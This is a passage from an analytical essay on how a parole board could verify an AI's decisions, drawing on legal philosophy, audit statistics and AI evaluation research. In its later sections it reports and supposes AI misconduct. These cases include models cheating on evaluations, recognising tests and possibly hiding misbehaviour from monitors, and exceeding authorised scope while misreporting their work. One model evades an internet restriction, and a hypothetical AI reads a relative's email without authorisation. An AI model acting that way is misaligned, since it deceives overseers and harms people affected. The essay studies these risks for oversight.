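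It therefore doesn't follow that a parole AI must misjudge a certain number of applicants, or that checking its decisions is no better than tossing a coin. The research is more useful to a board for deciding which answers to let the AI give. Bastounis and colleagues call an AI trustworthy only if it never answers incorrectly, and they show that such an AI, if it reasons consistently, must be able to say "I don't know". A board would probably accept a lower standard. But if the AI has to answer "release" or "refuse" for all 10,000 applicants, its guesses will look the same as the decisions it has good grounds for, and a verifier with limited time will not know which ones to check.

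An AI could also abuse the third answer, admitting ignorance, because it would never be wrong if it never decided anything. Irving and colleagues suggest that a judge should reward this answer only if the AI can defend it against its opponent. The opponent would win by showing that the question can be settled.

The board would still have to decide what happens to the applicants in the meantime. If the AI answered "I don't know" for one applicant in 25, the board would have to decide 400 cases a year itself, and those applicants would stay in prison until it did.

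## Whether there is a right decision to compare with

Some of the 400 applications that the AI hands back may lack a fact that the board could find out, such as whether the sister's husband has really moved out. With others, the AI may know every fact and still have no answer, because nothing in the instruction, the law or the board's earlier rulings settles the matter. If no decision on such an application is the right one, the board has nothing to compare its own decision with.

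People who base their trust on good results need there to be right decisions, or they can't count the AI's mistakes. A verifier also needs them to know what to test for. People who insist on right reasons depend less on there being a right decision, since a judge can reason well towards either of two defensible results. If neither result is the right one, the case for making a human answer for the decision is also stronger, because somebody has to choose and it matters who has the authority to do so.

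### Where the rules run out

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that a general rule has a core of clear cases and an edge of cases it does not decide. A rule against vehicles in a park plainly bans cars, but it does not settle whether a child may drive a toy car there. Hart thought that a judge who has to rule on the toy car uses discretion to make a little new law, ideally for sensible reasons, rather than discovering an existing answer.

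He gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot close such gaps in advance. They do not know every combination of facts that will arise, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they never imagined. Whoever wrote the park rule had not considered how much quiet to give up so that children could play with toy cars.

A very capable AI would largely remove ignorance of the facts. It could list every way the man of 61 might come to hit somebody. But the board would still not have decided whether a broken nose in a family quarrel should keep him in prison, and the AI could not discover the answer by learning more about him.

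Ronald Dworkin, Hart's best-known critic, denied that judges make new law in hard cases. One of his examples was *Riggs v. Palmer*, an 1889 New York case about a young man who had poisoned his grandfather to secure an inheritance. The statute on wills made no exception for murderers, but the court refused him the inheritance on the principle that people should not profit from their own wrongs. Dworkin concluded that the law contains principles as well as rules, so judges still have law to apply when the rules don't settle a case.

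In *Hard Cases* (1975), Dworkin imagined a judge called Hercules, who has superhuman skill and patience. Hercules works out which principles best fit and justify the legal system's past decisions as a whole, then decides the new case by those principles. He may conclude that some of the past decisions were mistakes, unlike an AI trained to reproduce all of them. Ordinary judges attempt the same task with less ability. Dworkin thought that hard cases almost always have a right answer, even if good lawyers never agree on what it is.

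Instruction A, to refuse only those who would commit a new violent offence, has a large core of clear cases. A man who would rob a shop at gunpoint is one, but it is less clear whether a shove in a queue would count. On Hart's account, Instruction B, to release an applicant whenever that serves the interests of justice, consists almost entirely of borderline cases. On Dworkin's account, it directs the AI to principles such as proportionate punishment and treating similar prisoners alike, and Hercules, his ideal judge, could work out what they require for each applicant.

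Hercules, Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, sounds like a specification for an advanced AI. But Dworkin did not claim that Hercules could prove his answers to anyone else, and he rejected the idea that a legal claim can be true only if someone can demonstrate it. So even if Dworkin was right, the board has no list of correct answers to score the AI against.

The dispute matters more when the AI reaches a decision that no human would have reached. If Dworkin is right, the AI may have found a correct answer that everyone else missed. If Hart is right and the application lies at the edge of the rule, there was no correct answer to find, and the AI has made a choice that the legislature left to the board.

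### Following the law and judging well

Experiments with real judges show how much the judgment that a decision is right depends on the standard used. In *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought* (2016), Spamann and Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a war-crimes appeal from an international tribunal. The case had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and the lower court had either followed a precedent or gone against it. Law professors predicted that the precedent would affect the judges more than the defendant's character would.

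In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (2024), Spamann and Klöhn compared 31 judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The judges' decisions varied strongly with sympathy for the defendant and not with the law, while the reverse was true of the students' decisions.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, GPT-4o was strongly influenced by the precedent but not by sympathy. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make it act more like the professional judges, but none worked.

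Posner and Saran then tested newer models, including GPT-5, in *Silicon Formalism*. The model had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied to a road accident. In some versions it acted as a judge in Wyoming, which has a firm rule that the law of the place of the accident applies. In others it acted as a judge in South Dakota, which has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. Posner said in a lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the AI models applied the law with complete consistency and made no mistakes, while human judges had been inconsistent on the same problem and had sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

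In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran say that whether the AI is the better judge may depend less on progress in AI than on questions about the nature of law that scholars have failed to settle for centuries. Cynthia Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes them as writing that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because humans can depart from a rule that would lead to a bad outcome. *Silicon Formalism* counts any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledges that a judge who departs from the obvious reading of a loose standard may be using the discretion that the standard allows.

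People who say the AI won are measuring it against the wording of the law, while those who say the judges won are probably measuring it against what competent humans decide. By the second standard, an AI can match the judges but never beat them. Posner and Saran's main reason for thinking GPT-4o did worse is that it decided like the students, who are presumably worse judges than the professionals. This is weak evidence because students may lack much of what a judge needs and still be right about a particular appeal.

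It is also unclear whether the human judges were being wise. With 31 judges and four versions of the war-crimes appeal, only about eight judges read each version. The precedent was weak, so a judge could reasonably have given it little weight. The original road accident experiment was larger. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave it to 61 federal judges and found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law made any difference.

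In a later summary, *Law matters less than we thought* (2023), Spamann and Klerman add that judges who were supposed to apply the looser standard tended to decide by the older rule about the place of the accident. Judges also somewhat favoured the injured party under either test. A parole board that wanted its AI to copy human departures from the rules would have to know whether those departures were discretion, such as softening a harsh rule for a good reason, or mistakes, such as using the wrong test out of habit.

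The alternative, an AI that never departs from its instruction, causes problems under both of the board's instructions. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) compared three AI models with laypeople and legal professionals in six experiments that produced about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced the law against justice in the individual case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking for reasons made little difference.

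Under instruction A, such a model would refuse the man of 61 because of the broken nose, however harsh that seemed. Under instruction B, it might release a prisoner who had served 14 years when the law required at least 15. The models were somewhat more flexible when asked to predict what judges would decide than when asked to decide for themselves, but they were still much more rigid than people. A board that relied on predicted decisions for a human sense of balance would therefore get only part of it.

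### Asking a model what a phrase means

Even a board that wants its AI to stick to the wording needs to know what the words mean. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier and left with the money after about a minute. His sentence would be longer if he had "physically restrained" anyone. Kevin Newsom, one of the appeal judges, asked three AI models ten times each what the phrase ordinarily means. The definitions in their answers varied in wording but consistently required tangible force, through either bodily contact or some device. The court nevertheless held that the longer sentence applied.

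Newsom's test was about how people ordinarily use a phrase, which is not always how a court applies it. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026), which discusses this case among others, says that AI interpretation has to bridge two gaps before courts can rely on it. Bridging the *reliability gap* means showing that the answer does not depend on irrelevant details, such as how someone phrased the question. Bridging the *epistemic gap* means showing that the method measures what it is supposed to measure. A large, carefully run survey that asked buyers of breakfast cereal how hot the sun is would give a reliable result, but it would measure their opinions rather than the sun's temperature.

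To examine reliability, Grimmelmann and colleagues revisited case studies by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, whom they consider the most careful advocates of the method. One concerned a prenuptial agreement under which the length of the marriage depended on when a divorce petition "is filed". Arbel and Hoffman asked an older OpenAI model which filing counted if one spouse filed a petition and withdrew it, and a new one was filed some years later. The model gave the word "second" a probability of 94.72% and "first" 0.68%.

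However, when Grimmelmann and colleagues tested examples from the case studies, they found that the results depended on the choice of model, how the question was asked and minor technical settings, sometimes enough to change the outcome of a case. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' legal interpretations were unstable and differed from human judgments.

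The board could get stable answers by always using one model, one wording and one set of technical settings. Grimmelmann and colleagues point out that this would widen the epistemic gap, since each arbitrary choice needs a justification. The instability might be more useful as a warning. If rewording the question changes whether the AI counts a shove as a "violent offence", but not whether it counts an armed robbery as one, the shove may be a borderline case under the rule. If rewording also changes the answer for the robbery, the fault is in the AI.

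Such a warning would be most useful in hard cases. Newsom first consulted an AI after he had thought for hours about whether installing a trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy and had found the dictionaries unhelpful. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman show in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* that his result was brittle as well. They worry that judges will turn to AI mostly when unsure, which may be when it is most likely to fail. If Hart is right, some of the questions judges are unsure about have no correct answer, and an AI that answered one confidently would hide that the judge has a choice to make.

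The methods that some enthusiasts use to score AI judges do little to establish whether the decisions are right. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave the AI model Claude the briefs from Supreme Court cases and reported that it consistently decided them correctly, by which he meant as the Court had. When it disagreed with the Court, he found its answers reasonable, so almost any answer would have counted in its favor. The developers of an AI arbitrator called Arbitrus.ai had people check its rulings in 100 invented disputes. They checked whether the cited authorities existed and whether the ruling dealt with the issues and resolved the dispute, but a ruling for the wrong side could pass all of those checks.

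Grimmelmann and colleagues leave open the possibility that these gaps can close. They compare AI interpretation with trademark surveys, an empirical method that courts have come to accept. They also take no position on whether judging requires moral abilities that a machine lacks.

### A debt calculated as programmed

A system can follow its instructions exactly and still break the law. Robodebt, the Australian government's scheme to recover overpaid benefits between 2015 and 2019, did so without advanced AI. A person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight, but the government often had only a yearly figure from the tax office. The software divided that figure into 26 equal parts and compared each part with the income the person had reported for that fortnight. If the amounts did not match, the person had to show that they did not owe a debt.

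For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. She claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight only while she is out of work, and correctly reports that she has no income. The software averages her yearly income of A$26,000 over the whole year, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the software calculates that she should have received A$125 a fortnight instead of A$550. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a debt of A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

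In November 2019, in a Federal Court test case about one woman's debt, the government conceded that averaged income alone could not establish that she owed money. In 2021, a different judge of the same court approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that this averaging did not fit the legislation.

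The software made no errors when judged against its instruction, because its division was correct every time. But a competent caseworker would have asked the woman for her payslips. The law was also clear, because Parliament had tied the benefit to fortnightly income, and the agency that instructed the software was supposed to be carrying out Parliament's instructions. If a principal answers to someone else in this way, an AI can do exactly what its principal asked and still make the wrong decision.

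*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes using legal rules, principles and methods to specify how AI systems should act, and says that alignment research has generally overlooked them. In Robodebt, an AI that compared its instruction with the statute might have refused to average anyone's income. The proposal works well there because the rule clearly covers the woman's case. It would help much less with instruction B, because a law that requires the board to serve the interests of justice leaves open most of what the board must decide.

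An overall approval rate can also hide wrong decisions in individual cases. Unikowsky suggests having AI decide veterans' benefit claims and adjusting its prompts until a satisfactory percentage of veterans receive benefits. But if 600 of 1,000 claimants are entitled to a benefit, the AI could refuse 200 of them, approve 200 people who are not entitled, and still approve exactly 600. Unikowsky would allow veterans to appeal to a human judge, which might correct many of the wrongful refusals.

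### A judgment that nobody has made

Since an instruction can be badly worded or even unlawful, the board might tell the AI to decide as the board would if it knew the relevant facts and had time to reflect. Peter Railton, in *Facts and Values* (1986), similarly identified a person's good with what the person would want for themselves if they were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

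This standard appears to fill Hart's gap. The board has never decided whether a family quarrel should count under instruction A, but it would presumably reach a decision if it thought about it for long enough.

Reflection may not lead to a single answer. The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that nobody could take in full information about all the lives they might lead, partly because what a person learns first affects how they respond to what comes later. Similarly, board members who read the statement from the shopkeeper's family before the prisoner's letters may reach a different view from members who read the letters first. Suppose the AI could simulate the board's reflection in 1,000 different orders. If the board released the 61-year-old man in 970 of them, it would be fair to say that the board would release him on reflection. If it released him in 520, no fact about what the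 board would endorse could make either decision wrong.

Yudkowsky calls this kind of variation *spread* and thinks an AI should be less willing to act when there is a lot of it. A parole AI could follow the same policy and return close cases to the board. That would suit Posner, who said in his lecture that he would rather have a person than an AI toss the coin in such cases, because people could then argue about the result.

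It is also unclear whose reflection counts. Board members can disagree as widely as Louisiana's do, and they might still disagree after more thought. The principal can also leave the affected person out of its reflection. A government that wanted to save money might have reflected at length on Robodebt and still approved it. The board's considered judgment therefore needs legal limits, and the prisoner needs a way to enforce them.

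Even if the board's reflection would lead to a single answer, somebody has to confirm that the AI has predicted it correctly. Volokh's blind panel is too quick to do this, but the board could reflect on a sample. The AI would predict the board's decisions on 100 randomly chosen applications and keep the predictions sealed so that they could not sway the board, which would spend a full day on each application. If the AI matched the board's decision on 95 of the 100, it would probably match what the board would decide after a day on between 89% and 98% of all applications.

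A day might not be enough, so the board could return to 20 of the applications for a week each. If it changed its mind about only one, longer reflection would probably make little difference. If it changed its mind about seven, a day's thought would be a poor guide to its considered judgment, and nobody would know what it might decide after a month. The AI could also predict these changes. If the AI were usually right, the board would have some reason to believe its predictions about longer reflection, but would still be extrapolating from weeks to months.

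The sample cannot settle cases that depend on facts only the AI can establish. Even in a year, the board might not be able to absorb everything the forecast of the quarrel is based on. If the board reflects without the forecast, it is not considering all the relevant facts. If it accepts the forecast on the AI's word, its ruling may confirm what it would decide if the forecast is true, but someone else has to check the forecast. A hospital that uses AI to predict an unconscious patient's wishes is in a worse position, because it cannot ask the patient to reflect at all.

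## Whether a good record predicts the next decision

A board that knows what the right decisions would have been can at least count its AI's mistakes. Its auditors might check 300 decisions drawn at random and find none wrong. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an AI that gets 100 applications wrong every year could still pass.

### What 300 clean audits prove

If the AI decides a share p of all applications wrongly, the chance that n randomly chosen decisions are all right is (1 − p)^n. An AI that was wrong 5% of the time would get through 300 random audits without a mistake only about once in five million attempts, and one that was wrong 1% of the time would do so about once in 20.

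Statisticians often draw the line there and rule out any error rate that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is easy to work out:

1. Set the chance of a clean sample to 5%, so that (1 − p)^n = 0.05.
2. Take natural logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

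Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. With 300 clean audits, the upper bound on the error rate is 1%, or 100 wrong decisions a year out of 10,000. To show that the AI is wrong less than once in 10,000 decisions, the board would need about 30,000 clean audits. It would have to redo every decision it delegated over three years, which would take one person about 130 years at one audit per working day.

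The 95% confidence means that an AI with an error rate above 1% would have failed the audit at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that this AI has a 95% chance of being wrong less than 1% of the time, because that chance also depends on how likely the AI was to be worse than that before the audit. A board that bought an untested product should therefore be less reassured by the same clean sample than a board whose AI had done well for years elsewhere.

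If the auditors find one mistake in the 300, the bound rises to about 1.6%. The supplier will probably offer to fix the fault, but a repaired AI is a different system, so the board would have to start counting again.

Auditors also miss mistakes. If they miss half, they detect errors at a rate of p/2, so a clean sample shows that p/2 is below 3/n, and therefore that p is below 6/n. The bound doubles to 2%, or 200 wrong decisions a year. This assumes that all mistakes are equally easy to miss. If auditors never notice some kinds of mistake, such as a refusal that the AI made to avoid blame and defended with a plausible reason, no number of clean audits can put an upper bound on the rate of those mistakes.

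The bound is also an average over all applicants. The 100 mistakes it allows might all concern men over 60 who have served more than 20 years, and a random sample of 300 would include few such men. If the board decided only 200 applications from this group a year, it could audit them all.

### How far testing can go

Engineers have faced the same problem with software that controls aircraft and nuclear reactors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) apply the same formula to a system that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system would average about 10 billion hours between failures. Testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

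Testers cannot solve the problem by fixing bugs as they appear and assuming that the software will keep improving at the same pace. For one program, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required standard, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to show up. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood similarly concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

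Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that people can test quickly. If a system received one input a month in normal use and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would fall to about 16 days. But they add that somebody has to determine whether each answer is correct. For a parole AI, that is nearly all of the work, so testing would be slow even though the AI could probably run through 30,000 old files in a few days.

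If a parole board's members are wrong about 5% of applicants, a few hundred audits can show that an AI does better. The board does not need a failure rate of one in a billion. The limits of this evidence matter more when a single mistake is intolerable, as when a hospital lets an AI decide whether to withdraw life support, or when the AI makes a very large number of decisions. In a benefits system with five million claimants, an error rate of 1% would mean 50,000 wrong decisions.

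### Forecasting failures from near misses

Counting only mistakes overlooks near misses, and an AI that passed every test may have come close to failing some of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses to forecast failures too rare to appear in a test. A language model can give different answers to the same query, so the paper estimates the probability that each query will produce a bad answer. It then measures how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of queries.

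One forecasting method converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p). The score that only one query in n exceeds tends to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of n, so the method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of queries.

The parole board could run its AI many times on each of 1,000 old files. The AI might give a clearly wrong answer in 0.1% of runs on the worst file in 100, and in 1% of runs on the worst in 1,000. Extending the line gives 4.6% for the worst file in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. The board would then expect about one applicant a year to face a risk of nearly one in 20, although the highest rate in its test was 1%.

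Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the test sizes they tried, the share was 72%. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. In a separate experiment on whether models would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy themselves elsewhere, the forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points.

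With a factor-of-ten margin of error, a forecast of 4.6% could mean anything from about 0.5% to 46%. Jones and colleagues also never made forecasts for more than about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Their method would miss a fault that always affects a few files and never affects the rest, because there would be no near misses to extrapolate from.

### Which past cases count

All these calculations assume that the next applications will resemble the ones in the test. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases used to test a system and the cases it later decides. For example, a legislature might make a new group of prisoners eligible for parole. A prison might close its anger-management course, so new files lack a certificate the AI relied on. Lawyers might learn which phrases in a release plan tend to precede a favourable decision and put them in every application.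 Jones and colleagues did not study such changes. Butler and Finelli point out that if the chance of failure changes over time, testers have to measure it at each point they care about, which takes even more testing.

The board can reduce the problem by auditing current decisions continuously, but it will learn of a change late. At 25 audits a month, it would take a year to reach 300. If the AI's error rate suddenly rose to 5%, the first month's audits would have about a 72% chance of including at least one mistake. By then the AI would have decided about 830 applications, about 40 of them wrongly.

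Even if nothing changes, the board has to choose which past cases to judge the AI by. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The AI may have been right about 98% of all applicants, 90% of men over 60 who had served more than 20 years, and all nine of the men in that group who planned to live with a relative. The 61-year-old man from the earlier example belongs to all of these groups. The nine resemble him most, but nine correct decisions are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 28%. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so small a sample.) If the board keeps narrowing the group, it will eventually contain only him, and there will be no past cases to judge by.

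Ideally, the group would contain everyone who resembles him in the ways that affect whether the AI is right. To identify these, the board needs some idea of how the AI decides. If the AI refuses people to avoid blame, the man's notoriety matters more than his age, and the board should look at how the AI has treated other people whose crimes made headlines. So even someone who wants to judge the AI only by its results has to ask how it reaches them to know which results are relevant.

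### Mistakes in the marking

A record can also mislead because the marks are wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to compare models. A program marks each solution by running tests on it. OpenAI created the set in 2024 and had three experts review each candidate problem, partly to remove those whose tests might reject a correct solution.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, in which engineers examined 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that one of the company's models had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required particular details of the code, such as a function name not given in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not include.

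The 59.4% figure would probably be lower for the whole set, because models are more likely to fail faulty problems. But even if every other problem was sound, a model could lose marks for good work on about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%.

OpenAI also found that models could pass some tasks by recalling the solutions. Every leading model it checked could reproduce the original solution or details of the problem's wording for some tasks, which means it had seen those tasks in training. Passing them doesn't show that a model can solve new problems. Similarly, an AI trained on a parole board's old files could do well in a test on those files and badly on new ones.

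OpenAI recommended that others switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It has since audited that benchmark for similar faults.

Auditing parole decisions is harder than testing code with a program. Auditors have to rely on judgment, and when the AI refused a prisoner parole, they have no outcome to compare with its forecast. If they wrongly mark 2% of correct decisions as mistakes, a perfect AI will appear to make about six mistakes in 300. The board will review those six and clear the AI, but it is less likely to review the 294 that passed, so any mistakes the auditors missed will stay in the record as successes.

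Sometimes people know what the AI did but disagree about how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had this difficulty in June when it tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that it completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same test setup.

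When METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, as it usually does, the estimate was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it excluded them, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the next task will offer no chance to cheat. A parole AI might find the board's original ruling in an old file and copy it. Its answer would match the board's, but the next applicant's file will not contain a ruling.

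### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A board that relies on a test also assumes that the AI will behave the same way afterwards. But language models can sometimes recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

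These scores measure whether a model can recognise a test, but a model that can recognise one may still behave the same way. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which awareness of a test changed behaviour relevant to safety, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. It also cites a study of openly available models in which the effect on their answers was small at most. A board also cannot count on an AI to mention that it suspects a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned such suspicions, but says it is likely that they are sometimes aware of a test without revealing it.

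*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. If a parole AI recognised 80% of its tests and was careful only in those, mistakes could appear only in the other 20%. Three hundred tests without a mistake would then be consistent with an error rate as high as 5% in real use, instead of 1%.

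The board can avoid much of this problem by auditing real decisions, chosen only after the AI has made them, so that the AI cannot tell in advance which applications the auditors will see. This does not help before the board starts using the AI, when the board has only test results. It also works only while the audits continue, since the AI might behave differently if it learned that they had stopped.

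METR was partly reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. It says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. Good behaviour can't always be a reason for concern, or no AI could earn confidence by behaving well. But the worry is reasonable if a company has trained a model to avoid the faults that its monitors detect, because the model could learn either to stop misbehaving or to hide its misbehaviour.

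METR did this evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Deciding well and staying within bounds

A record of right and wrong decisions leaves out what the AI did to reach them. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, in internal tests the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set. It could continue without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

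Rai (2026) adds in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and how it reported its work to users. The model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks, and Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it is hard to make a model push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope.

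A parole AI with this fault might log in to the sister's email account to check whether her husband had really moved away. Its forecast would be more accurate, and auditors who assessed only the decision would give it full credit. But the board never authorised it to read her email, and would probably be appalled to find out. If the AI also misreported where it got the information, the auditors might never discover what it had done.

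The board would therefore need a second record, taken from computer logs rather than the AI's own account, of which systems the AI used and what it did there. Such monitoring can work. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model got around a restriction on internet access and reached a public chatbot. The company's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, though stopping the training run took about two and a half hours.

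Outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra mostly from OpenAI's description of its own tests. The news reports do not give the rate at which the model exceeded its authority. The case is partly a success for testing, because OpenAI found the problem before release. But it also shows that a good record may not carry over to a new version, since Rai reports more deceptive behaviour than in the model's predecessor. If a supplier replaced the parole AI every three months and the board audited 25 decisions a month, no version would have more than 75 audits. Even if all 75 were clean, its error rate could be as high as 4%.

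### Holding people to the same standard

Supporters of the AI can fairly reply that no human decider has passed such tests either. Human board members also behave differently when someone is watching. They may read a file more carefully if a reporter is in the room or an appeal is likely, and they too meet applicants unlike any they have seen before. A board may reject an AI because nobody has shown that its error rate is below 1 in 10,000, but it has no better evidence about its own members.

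People have long experience of why other people behave better when watched, so a board chair can guess when a colleague will cut corners. She has much less to go on with an AI. A board has also known many members over the years, which gives it some idea of what the next one will be like. Three hundred audits of one AI test only that system, so they are weak evidence about any other.

The most important difference is that one model's mistake can repeat across thousands of cases. Suppose ten board members each decide 1,000 applications a year, and each has a 5% chance every year of adopting a mistaken rule that makes her wrongly refuse 100 people. An AI that decides all 10,000 applications has the same 5% chance, but its mistaken rule would wrongly refuse 1,000 people. Both average 50 wrongful refusals a year. But if the members' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that more than half of them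 adopt a mistaken rule in the same year, and so wrongly refuse at least 600 people, is about 1 in 360,000. The AI has a 1 in 20 chance of wrongly refusing 1,000 people in a year.

Repetition also makes a mistake easier to find. If the AI wrongly refuses 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, 30 random audits have about a 96% chance of including at least one of these refusals. The board could then reopen all the affected cases, and the supplier could correct the fault everywhere at once, whereas nobody can correct the habits of ten people at once. This helps only if the auditors recognise the mistake, and it helps less with rare faults. If a mistaken rule affected only 20 applicants a year, 300 random audits would miss all of them more often than not.

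An appeal offers less protection if the same AI hears it, because the AI may well make the same mistake again. The board might instead have three AIs vote on each application, as Volokh suggests for AI judges. If each was wrong about 2% of applicants and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be wrong about only 12 people in 10,000. If their mistakes overlapped, the majority could be wrong about as many as 300, more than the 200 each AI would get wrong alone.

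Butler and Finelli discuss an experiment that tested whether separately written programs fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their faults had been unrelated.

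## Whether the outcome can show that the decision was right

Auditors may disagree about a file, but whether a released prisoner commits a violent offence is a matter of fact. Under instruction A, to release every applicant who would not commit one, the board could therefore check the AI's decisions by waiting to see how people behave. Suppose the AI releases 4,000 of the 10,000 applicants, and 400 of those released go on to commit a violent offence. Leaving aside unreported crimes, the board knows that the AI made 400 wrong releases.

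The board cannot count the wrongful refusals in the same way, because a man in prison has no chance to show that he would have lived peacefully outside. There could be none or as many as 6,000, so the AI's overall error rate could be anywhere from 4% to 64%, and the board would see the same outcomes.

Researchers call this problem *selective labels*, because the decision selects which outcomes anyone sees. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail and notes that it arises wherever a decision screens people in or out. A bank, for example, never learns whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan.

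Selective labels make a harsh AI look good. If the AI released only the 1,000 safest applicants and 20 of them offended, the failure rate the board sees would fall from 10% to 2%, even if thousands of harmless people stayed in prison. If an AI refuses notorious prisoners to avoid blame, nobody can see which of those refusals were mistakes. Retraining it on new outcomes would not help much, because there would be none for the people it always refuses.

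### Releasing 60 people by lot

The board could find out by releasing some of the people the AI refused. Suppose it releases 60 of the 6,000, chosen at random, and 42 of them (70%) commit no violent offence. At 95% confidence, between about 57.5% and 80% of all 6,000 would have committed none, so the AI wrongly refused roughly 3,450 to 4,800 people. Even the lower figure is more than eight times the number of wrong releases.

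The other 18 would commit violent offences against people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The board would have released those 18 against the AI's forecast only to measure its accuracy. A defender could reply that the experiment freed 42 people who would otherwise have stayed in prison needlessly, and that the board already tolerates 400 violent offenders among its ordinary releases. But 30% of the people released in the experiment would offend, three times the rate among those the AI chose to release. The board also could not have known beforehand that most of the 60 were harmless.

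Safer versions of the experiment answer narrower questions. The board could draw the 60 from applicants whom the AI only just refused, but would then learn nothing about those it refused with confidence. The board could also supervise all 60 closely, but a man who sees a probation officer every day may behave better than he would without that supervision.

### Comparing strict judges with lenient ones

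Researchers who study bail have looked for ways to avoid such experiments. A US judge deciding on bail has to predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared judges with an algorithm trained on New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. The algorithm used only information that the judges had at the hearing, but the researchers knew what defendants did next only if a judge had released them.

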